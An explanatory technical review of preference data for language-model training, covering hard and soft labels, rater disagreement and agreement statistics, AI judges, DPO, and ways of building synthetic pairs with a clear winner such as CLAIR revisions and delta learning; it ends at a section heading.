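# Clear-cut synthetic pairs and contested human preferences as training data for language models

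## What a preference label says and what it leaves out

Preference training comes late in building a language model, when the model can already continue text and follow instructions. Developers use it to steer the model toward responses that people find helpful and safe. For each prompt, they obtain two responses and mark one as better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a *preference pair*. Training on many such pairs shifts the model toward responses like the chosen ones and away from responses like the rejected ones.

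Some developers build pairs with a clear winner, for instance by matching a correct solution to a maths problem with a wrong one. Others ask people to compare two plausible responses, and the people disagree about which is better. These are very different kinds of evidence, but the training software usually receives them in the same form.

### Two pairs, one record

Suppose somebody asks how many minutes there are in three hours. Response A is "180, since each hour has 60." Response B is "Three hours minute is 60 and so 63 of hours." Ten people compare the two, and all pick A. This is a *clear-cut pair*, meaning that nearly every competent judge would pick the same response.

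The other example starts from a real prompt: "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" It comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four human judgments on each. One response spends 356 words on factors to consider. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement about length. Suppose ten people judge it, and six pick the long response (A) while four pick the short one. Some readers want the factors laid out, and others want a quick answer. This is a *contested pair*, meaning that informed people split on it for reasons other than error.

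Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, sets out a preference record with three fields: prompt, chosen and rejected. In its example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen completion is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". There is no field for the number of votes or for how strongly anyone felt. The minutes pair, with a vote of ten to nothing, and the necklace pair, with a vote of six to four, are therefore both recorded as "A beat B".

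A record of this kind is a *hard label*, which shows which response won but not the degree of agreement. Sometimes the dataset builder collected this information and then discarded it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes early projects that asked people to rate each comparison on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. Lambert also warns against taking "chosen" to mean "correct", because the chosen response is only the better of the two and both may be wrong.

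A hard label leaves out two quantities that are easy to confuse: the share of people who agree with it and how strongly any one of them feels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The choices alone don't show which preference is stronger. Agreement among judges can stand in for strength, and so can response time, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. Both are rough proxies. Some people are quick regardless of how much they care, so *ResponseRank* compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those of a single annotator.

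### Who wrote it, who labelled it, how far apart it is

The builder of a preference dataset makes three separate choices: who writes the responses, who labels them, and how far apart judges find the two responses in a pair. Almost any combination is possible, so synthetic pairs aren't necessarily clear-cut and human pairs aren't necessarily contested, though people often speak as if they were.

The term "human preference data" can mislead, because people may have supplied only the labels. In the standard procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, one language model writes both responses and people then say which they prefer.

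If a second model replaces the people as judge, the pair is entirely synthetic. Lambert traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model reads a written principle and two responses and picks the one that fits the principle better. The resulting pair is not necessarily clear-cut, because the judge picks a winner even when two samples from one model differ by little more than phrasing.

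Human labels can be close to unanimous. Zhang and colleagues identify a class of "high-agreement" preferences, on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds evidence from an audit of HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators give each preference a signed strength from −3 to 3, with no zero. The audit hides one annotator's judgment and compares it with the strength of the others, using only pairs that have at least three judgments and on which the remaining annotators all lean the same way. Hiding a judgment is necessary because agreement was 100 percent at every strength when the audit reused the annotations that had produced the label. The stronger the visible judgments, the more likely the hidden annotator was to agree. This result covers only pairs on which the visible annotators were unanimous,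 so it is good evidence that clear-cut human pairs exist and can be found, but little evidence about contested ones.

| Responses | Label | In the eyes of judges |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled twice | AI judge | Often close |
| A strong model and a weak one | Builder gives the win to the strong model | Usually far apart |
| Models | People, who agree | Far apart |
| Models | People, who split (the necklace) | Contested |

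The second row of the table is *delta learning*. Lambert reports that the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with it, using chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and rejected responses from the 0.6-billion version.

How much two answers differ in their text has little to do with how strongly judges agree on which is better. The two necklace answers look nothing alike, yet people split almost evenly between them. A pair can also be contested even when a labeller is consistent. If an AI judge picked the long necklace answer a hundred times out of a hundred, its label would be very repeatable, but people would still disagree about the pair. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic preference data is the reverse, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges keep identifying a winner even where humans disagree.

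### The number behind the label

A preference label leaves out the *preference probability*, p, which is the share of a stated population of judges who prefer the first response to the second. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines p as the expected value of a randomly chosen person's answer, scored 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. Training data never contains p itself. Each stored judgment is one draw, like one toss of a weighted coin.

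A few judgments can mislead badly. For the necklace pair, where p = 0.6, a builder who asks one judge will record the short answer as the winner four times in ten. Azar and colleagues point out that a pair with a true p of 0.8 can easily look unanimous. With three judges, the chance that all of them pick the favourite is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

The value of p depends on the stated population as well as on the responses. Suppose the ten necklace judges come from a pool that is 60 percent gift shoppers who like detail, of whom 80 percent prefer the long answer, and 40 percent people reading on their phones, of whom 30 percent prefer it. Then p = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the pool changes to 30 percent shoppers and 70 percent phone readers, p falls to 0.45, and the majority now prefers the short answer even though no individual has changed their mind. *AI of the People,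 by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about legitimacy: the people whom a system affects are typically not the ones who annotate its data, yet they may have views on which labels to use and which sources to trust.

A *soft label* records an estimate of p, such as 0.6, instead of only the winner. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several ways to get one from an AI judge. The builder can ask the judge many times and average its verdicts, ask it for a numerical score, or use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that stand for each verdict. The estimate can also come from human votes, though there may be only one vote when annotation is expensive. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) incorporates soft labels into the training methods described below. A soft label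 from repeated queries to one AI judge measures how often that judge gives the same verdict, which may be far from the share of people who agree with it.

### Noise and disagreement

When nine of ten judges pick response A over response B, the tally doesn't show whether the tenth judge made a mistake or disagreed. The judge may have been tired and clicked the wrong button, which is an example of *label noise*, a label that differs from the one the judge would give after careful thought. The judge may also have read both responses carefully and preferred B.

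*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise from signal in judges' disagreements by their cause. Inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes produce noise, which a builder can generally remove by fixing the error or rewriting the instructions. The paper treats disagreement as signal, to be kept and analysed, when a task requires judges to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

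If the dissent is noise, taking the majority of more votes will recover the answer that everyone would have given without error. If the dissent is real disagreement, more votes give a better estimate of p, but a majority label discards that estimate and records only which answer got more votes. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in the human datasets they studied reflects differing preferences rather than annotator error, which goes against the usual practice of treating dissent as noise.

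### From preferences to scores

Most training methods need a link between p and some measure of quality. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assigns each response a single number, its reward r, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. If the long necklace answer has a reward of 1.4 and the short one 1.0, the difference is 0.4 and p is about 0.60. Rewards of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same p. The difference has to be about 4.6 for 99 judges in 100 to prefer A, as they might with the minutes pair. No finite difference gives a p of exactly 1.

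This formula is convenient, but it makes the strong assumption that each response has one reward shared by all judges. Under Bradley–Terry, a p of 0.6 therefore means only that the long answer is slightly better. This reduces the fairly firm views of the shoppers and the phone readers to a small difference in quality. The formula also merges the two quantities that the hard label left out, since a wide reward gap represents both strong preference and broad agreement.

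### Two ways of training on pairs

The older method uses a *reward model*. Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. They train it on the pairs so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the recorded winners. The next phase, reinforcement learning, doesn't use the pairs. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model has to infer whatever the labels left out. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models produce similar score gaps between the two responses in contested and high-agreement pairs, even when the training set includes every individual vote.

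Without a constraint, reinforcement learning would push the model toward whatever text scores highest, including odd text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly wrong. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model moves away from it. The penalty is a setting called β multiplied by the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, the KL divergence is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.1 its penalty is 0.23 units of reward, and training favours the response only if its reward makes up for that. According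 to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Solving for the reward shows that any trained model implies a reward for each response. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

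Training can then use the pairs directly. For each pair, DPO computes how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. This quantity, the *margin* h, is multiplied by β and replaces the reward difference in the formula above. The algorithm then adjusts the language model to make the recorded winner more probable, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The model generates no new responses during training, and no second model scores them. The reference model still constrains training, but Azar and colleagues show that this constraint weakens as the recorded preferences approach certainty, and hard labels make every pair look certain.

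### What a dataset builder has to decide

A builder choosing between clear-cut and contested pairs faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. How contested is the existing data? Answering this takes several judgments per pair and some way to tell noise from disagreement.
2. If clear-cut pairs are wanted, how should the builder make them, and check that the winner really is beyond dispute?
3. What else separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones? If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, the model may learn length.
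4. Which loss suits the labels? DPO's logistic loss and the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the alternative from Azar and colleagues, respond differently to a pair marked as certain.
5. What should happen to a six-to-four vote? The builder can drop the pair, keep only the majority's choice, keep every vote, or store a soft label.
6. Does the trained model treat six to four as if it were ten to nothing?
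7. Which kind of data holds up better on prompts unlike those in the training set?

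## Measuring how contested a dataset is

A dataset with one vote per pair can't show how many of its pairs are contested. To measure this, the builder draws a random sample of pairs, asks several people to judge each one independently, and keeps every vote along with an identifier for the person who cast it. The builder then computes how much the raters agree beyond chance and reads some of the pairs they disagreed on. Keeping individual votes also lets other researchers study the disagreements. HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of human ratings, originally contained only combined scores, and Zhang and colleagues could study its disagreements only because its creators helped them release the individual ratings.

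### What to ask the raters

Raters need to be able to mark a tie and to state how strong their preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues found that 26 percent of the annotations in MultiPref are ties. A forced choice would have turned each tie into a vote for A or B, and some of the resulting splits would have reflected indifference rather than disagreement. Strength ratings similarly help distinguish raters who strongly disagree from those who only slightly prefer opposite responses and are close to a tie.

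The estimate of p also has to account for ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. This is sensible, but it gives 0.5 both for four ties and for a two-to-two split between people with firm opposing views. A builder who wants to tell indifference from disagreement should keep the vote counts as well as the estimate.

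### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who picked at random would still agree on about half the pairs. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and pick the same response on 70 of them. If each rater picks response A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

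Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label, so κ can be low even when raters almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs met a design requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5 percent, so κ was 0. This rarely happens with preference votes if the builder shuffles which response comes first, but the possibility is a good reason to publish the raw agreement percentage next to κ.

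On a graded scale, some disagreements are worse than others. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a quadratic-weighted κ, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On its scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

Kappa is an average over the dataset, so it can't show which pairs are contested. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half, two raters agree 75 percent of the time and κ is 0.5. A dataset in which every pair splits about 85 to 15 gives the same κ. Only the first dataset divides easily into clear-cut and contested pairs.

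### How often raters split

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each MultiPref pair has votes from two people with graduate degrees in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each HelpSteer2 pair has three to five raters, who scored each response separately for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted those scores into preferences by treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

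The paper calls a pair *diverging* if its raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. About 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition. The paper's headline figure of "over 30%" holds for the two datasets pooled, but not for HelpSteer2 alone. Pairs on which each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it were more common in HelpSteer2 (15 percent) than in MultiPref (11 percent), even though HelpSteer2 had a smaller share of diverging pairs overall. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic-weighted κ, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

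These figures don't show that MultiPref is the more contested dataset. Its raters compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's preferences come from subtracting one response's score from the other's. Having more raters also makes disagreement more likely. If the population splits 60/40 on a pair, three raters will disagree 72 percent of the time and four raters 84 percent of the time.

NVIDIA's own papers report much higher agreement. For helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, κ was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, and 0.791 after a final filter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a later dataset. The higher agreement comes partly from better instructions and partly from selection. Both teams kept only the three annotations of each item that agreed most, and dropped items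 on which even those three were far apart. In total, the HelpSteer2 team removed about half of all annotations.

This kind of selection can make annotators appear to agree when they don't. Whenever five people choose between two responses, at least three of them agree, so keeping the three closest votes would make every pair look unanimous. Selection also inflates agreement on a graded scale, though less strongly. A κ of 0.89 therefore measures agreement after filtering, while the figure from before filtering shows how contested the original pairs were. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences they filtered out may reflect individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

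### Why raters split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the scheme, and agreed moderately well on the full set of causes (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What the raters differ on |
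|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Style |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Style |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Style |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Style, or the expected reader |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | What the user meant |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Values |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | Values |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether the model should attempt the task |
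| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Correctness |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. People also disagree when a prompt is underspecified, because each response may be a good answer to a different interpretation of it. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input.

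Only three categories clearly involve values. In one example, a user asked for help designing a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one model refused while the other agreed enthusiastically. Such splits are common in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, probably because their prompts differ. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 raters had instructions to flag unsafe content. A dataset may show few value conflicts because few of its prompts raise them.

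The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as hallucinated facts, not mistakes by the raters. Raters may split on such a pair because only one of them noticed the error, which is label noise, or because they all noticed it and weighed it differently, which is disagreement. The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a 14 percent share could easily be off by seven points in either direction.

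Raters' own explanations don clearly contradict this picture. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up in which raters explained their choices in writing, only 5.9 percent of the reasons mentioned stylistic factors. But that count excludes verbosity and complexity, which the dataset treats as separate attributes, and it covers all pairs, not just those on which raters disagreed. The guidelines also told raters to focus on substance, which may have affected their explanations more than their preferences.

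### Telling noise from disagreement

Reading a pair that split the raters shows why people might disagree about it, but not whether these raters actually disagreed, since one of them may have misread a sentence. Researchers can check by showing the same person the same pair again.

Suppose that all raters have the same considered view of a pair, and that each judgment independently departs from it with probability e. One person judging the pair twice gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), and three people split with probability 3e(1 − e). Label noise alone therefore makes three raters split one and a half times as often as a single rater reverses, even if e varies from pair to pair. A higher rate of splits suggests real disagreement.

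*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) measures disagreement on a related task, in which three native speakers of an Arabic dialect label each online comment as sexist or not. The raters correctly labelled 98.3 percent of hidden test items that had a clear answer, and when they saw a comment again, they repeated their earlier label 93.4 percent of the time. Reversals at that 6.6 percent rate would by themselves split the raters on about 10 percent of comments. The raters actually split on 34.1 percent, so most of the splits came from disagreement rather than inconsistency.

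Preference judgments can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to rejudge 75 pairs of answers to their own past questions. They picked the same side 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59 percent where they had said "slightly". If raters change their judgments 32 percent of the time, that alone could split three raters on 48 percent of pairs, which is more than the share of diverging pairs in either of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and a tie on the second visit counted as a change. Still, it is unclear how much of the disagreement in those datasets would remain if the same raters judged the pairs again. The lower consistency on slight preferences also supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to leave out such pairs.

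Repeating pairs takes little extra work if the dataset's builder plans for it. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, along with a few "catch" pairs whose two responses were identical. Reversing the order reveals raters who favour whichever response comes first, and the catch pairs reveal raters who aren't reading.

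Raters sometimes reverse themselves for reasons other than carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who have no preference but answer anyway from people who form one on the spot, depending on what they happen to notice. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the same dataset, a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got both an 87 and a 54 from a single rater, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In a second dataset, the less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Extra votes from the same pool won't average out this kind of inconsistency, because it shifts scores in one direction.

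Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret the instructions. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "supportive", both will pass every check. Their disagreement looks like a difference in preference, but clearer instructions might remove it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that separates several sources of disagreement, including item difficulty, rater bias and momentary noise. It also offers a test of whether one shared truth or a different truth for each person better describes a task.

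### What a unanimous vote can show

Many dataset builders look for clear-cut pairs by keeping those on which all raters agree. This is a weak test when there are only a few raters. If the population splits 60/40 on a pair, three raters all agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28. In 0.064 / 0.28, or 23 percent, of those cases, all three pick the less popular response. With five raters, the chance of unanimity falls to 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or 8.8 percent.

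| Population split | Three raters unanimous | Of these, for the minority's choice | Five raters unanimous | Of these, for the minority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 28% | 23% | 8.8% | 12% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 1.5% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 95/5 | 86% | under 0.1% | 77% | under 0.1% |

The share of contested pairs left after filtering depends on the share in the original dataset. If half the pairs split 98/2 and half split 60/40, 23 percent of the pairs that survive a three-rater filter are still contested, and 9 percent of those that survive a five-rater filter are. The filter lowers the share of contested pairs but doesn't establish that any particular pair is clear-cut. To rule out a p below 0.9 at the usual 5 percent significance level, a builder would need 29 votes, all for the same response. Stricter filters also discard more clear-cut pairs. Five raters fail to agree on nearly a quarter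 of pairs that split 95/5.

Unanimous agreement in one small panel also often fails to carry over to another. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of them. This needn't mean that the two groups want different things, because chance alone would produce that many reversals if, on about a fifth of these pairs, 60 percent of each group preferred the same response. The six models in the dataset ranked the same overall whichever panel was used, so a stable leaderboard is not evidence that the labels on individual pairs are stable.

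Some recent datasets have enough votes to estimate p directly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions with 25 votes on each, and the votes are often close to evenly divided. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer in a pair, all 25 votes would agree only about three times in a million. Still, 25 votes are only enough to estimate a p of 0.6 to within about 0.2. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 of its response sets, and 44 percent of the annotations include a written reason, which helps explain why people disagreed.

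Their study also gives a reason to distrust low disagreement. People can only disagree about differences that the responses contain. A grieving person may want a religious answer or a secular one, but if both responses are secular, the votes can't show that preference. When the researchers drew four responses from one model, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no answer reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting an emphasis on security. Such answers appeared far more often when the researchers used a single prompt to ask the model for four responses with diverse values.

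### Why an AI judge can't supply the missing votes

Running an AI judge many times is cheap, but it measures only the judge's own consistency and can't replace a panel of people. The judge can give the same verdict every time on a pair that divides people, such as the necklace pair.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict for the pair. Eleven runs were enough to recover the 50-run majority with 95 percent probability, but the two judges' majorities matched on only 76 percent of the pairs (κ of 0.51). Some of the variation in an AI judge's verdicts comes from the order in which the responses appear. In Jha's tests, three newer open models reversed between 24 and 45 percent of their verdicts when the two responses were swapped.

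A judge can also be very consistent and still be a poor guide to human opinion. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3 percent of the responses, and the other on 92.3 percent. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, although the nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967.

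Those are weak judges, but stronger ones raise a related problem. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares human verdicts on research ideas with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The two AI judges agreed with each other 82 percent of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 44 percent of the time. People and AI judges rarely picked opposite winners, and in many of their disagreements one picked a winner and the other called a tie. A dataset builder who relied on the two models would still have judged these comparisons much less contested than people found them.

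A judge's uncertainty contains a little information about human disagreement. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the spread of one judge's probabilities correlated weakly with the spread of human votes in most settings, and not at all in others. A panel of different models does better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 text-labelling studies and measures the chance that two randomly drawn model labels differ. In the studies with more reliable human labels, this chance rose from 0.075 on texts where the human coders agreed to 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. This chance could help a builder decide which pairs to send to more people, though it isn't an estimate of p.

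## Building pairs with an unambiguous winner

Keeping only the pairs on which a few raters agree leaves in some contested pairs and discards some clear-cut ones. Dataset builders can instead decide the winner in advance by producing the two responses in a way that should make one better. They can do this with an instruction, an edit, a difference in model size or a judge's score. None of these methods involves checking whether people agree with the result, so the synthetic pairs are clear-cut only if the method worked.

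### Opposite prompts to one model

An early method asks the same model for a good answer and a bad one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made two versions of each conversation, one with a short note in brackets asking for, say, a harmless response and the other with a note asking for a harmful one. The model answered both, and the answer to the good instruction became the chosen response. The two notes were worded almost identically so that the answers would differ in little besides harmfulness.

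In one of their examples, a user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an insulting claim about that person. The chosen response calls this a bad idea and warns of unintended consequences. The rejected one begins "By all means, please do". When the same model answered the unmodified prompt twice, both answers went along with the user, but an AI judge still preferred one by 0.577 to 0.422.

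Giving a model opposite instructions produces a clear winner only if the model follows them, which small models often fail to do. Yang and colleagues tested the labels indirectly, by training a reward model on the pairs and comparing its choices with 2,000 human judgments. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the reward model's choices matched the human judgments on 64.4 percent of helpfulness pairs but only 52.4 percent of harmlessness pairs, barely better than chance. These figures aren't label error rates, because the human-labelled test pairs included close calls, but they show that opposite instructions don't guarantee good training data.

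The researchers also had an AI judge relabel the same responses. When a 7-billion-parameter model both wrote and judged the responses, the original labels gave much better results: GPT-4 preferred the model trained on them in 86 percent of harmlessness comparisons. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figure fell to 54.6 percent, and the relabelled data gave better results for story outlines. The instruction that produced a response is a better guide to its label than a weak judge's opinion, but a better judge can presumably catch the cases where the writing model didn't follow the instruction.

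### Improving or damaging one response

Two answers written separately differ in many ways unrelated to quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CLAIR that reduces these differences. The model to be trained writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then revises it for clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response.

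In the sample pair, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and a question about how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is. The original answer gives the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another. The revision gives three both times and keeps the original's outline and verdict. It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, which some readers would call padding, so even a light revision can add something people might dispute.

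To test whether the tight contrast mattered, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a second dataset in which the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote each chosen response from scratch. Both datasets used the same 32,000 prompts and took their rejected responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Chosen and rejected responses shared 43 percent of their distinct tokens in the CLAIR data and 24 percent in the other set. They trained the Llama model on each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in points at the best checkpoint of each run. APO-zero is a loss from the same paper that explicitly raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

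| Training data | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answers (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Stronger model's own answers | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Revision beat free writing under both losses, though most of its benefit appeared only with APO-zero. On a later version of the benchmark, DPO did better on CLAIR data, gaining up to 5.05 points.

In CLAIR, the revision should beat the original answer because the reviser is the stronger model and starts from that answer. This fails when the reviser introduces a mistake or has nothing to fix, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues concede that a good answer is often hard to improve with small changes. They judged the revisions by the trained model's scores, which are weak evidence of how many individual revisions failed.

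The builder can also work in the other direction, starting with a good response and deliberately damaging it. Suppose a cyclist covers 45 kilometres in 3 hours and a solution correctly gives an average speed of 15 kilometres per hour. The builder changes the result of the division to 18 and carries the error through to the final answer. The original solution is then labelled as chosen and the altered one as rejected.

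Pairing a response with a deliberately damaged copy produces no real winner if the original was already wrong or the edit did no harm. If 8 percent of originals are wrong and 5 percent of edits are harmless, only 0.92 × 0.95, or 87 percent, of the pairs have a good original and a worse copy. In maths and programming, a builder can find nearly all the failures by checking that the original passes a test and the damaged version doesn't. There is no such test for an essay. Some readers may even prefer an essay with a paragraph cut, since length is the most common reason that raters disagree. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggest targeted corruption as a source of pairs but leave it to future work.

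### A strong model over a weak one

Delta learning gives the same prompt to a larger and a smaller model from the same family and treats the larger model's answer as the winner, so it needs neither an edit nor a judge. For example, if the prompt asks for the price of a £40 shirt at 25 percent off, the larger model might correctly answer £30 while the smaller one subtracts 25 from 40 and answers £15.

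Geng and colleagues tested whether a model could improve by training on pairs in which weaker models wrote both responses. In a pilot, they took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and kept only responses from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses. DPO raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen responses, lowered it to 56.1. The 3B model's average rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO and fell to 54.0 with supervised fine-tuning.

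In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
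| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

No training response had more than three headings in the run that took the model to 81.1 headings. The model learned that more headings are better and added them until nearly every word was one. This is strong evidence that DPO can learn a direction from pairs in which both responses are poor, but it is also a warning, because nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop.

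A third experiment again used general quality. The chosen responses were the 8B model's own answers, and the rejected ones came from the 3B model from the same family, so no chosen response could be better than what the 8B model already wrote. The average rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model, a linear classifier whose parameters are a vector. Its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between that vector and the correct one. Call this cosine α₀ for the student and α_c and α_r for the two teachers who supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1, has a component of α_c − α_r along the correct direction. If the teachers score 0.3 and 0.1, that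 component is +0.2, even though both may be far worse than the student. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Training helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0

where s measures how far those errors line up with the student's own. For a student at 0.8 and a teacher gap of 0.2, s has to stay below 0.09. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and s is usually close to zero. The proof also requires stopping in time, before the student absorbs the teachers' errors. It covers linear classifiers and not language models, but it shows that the idea is coherent.

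### Matching a more expensive recipe

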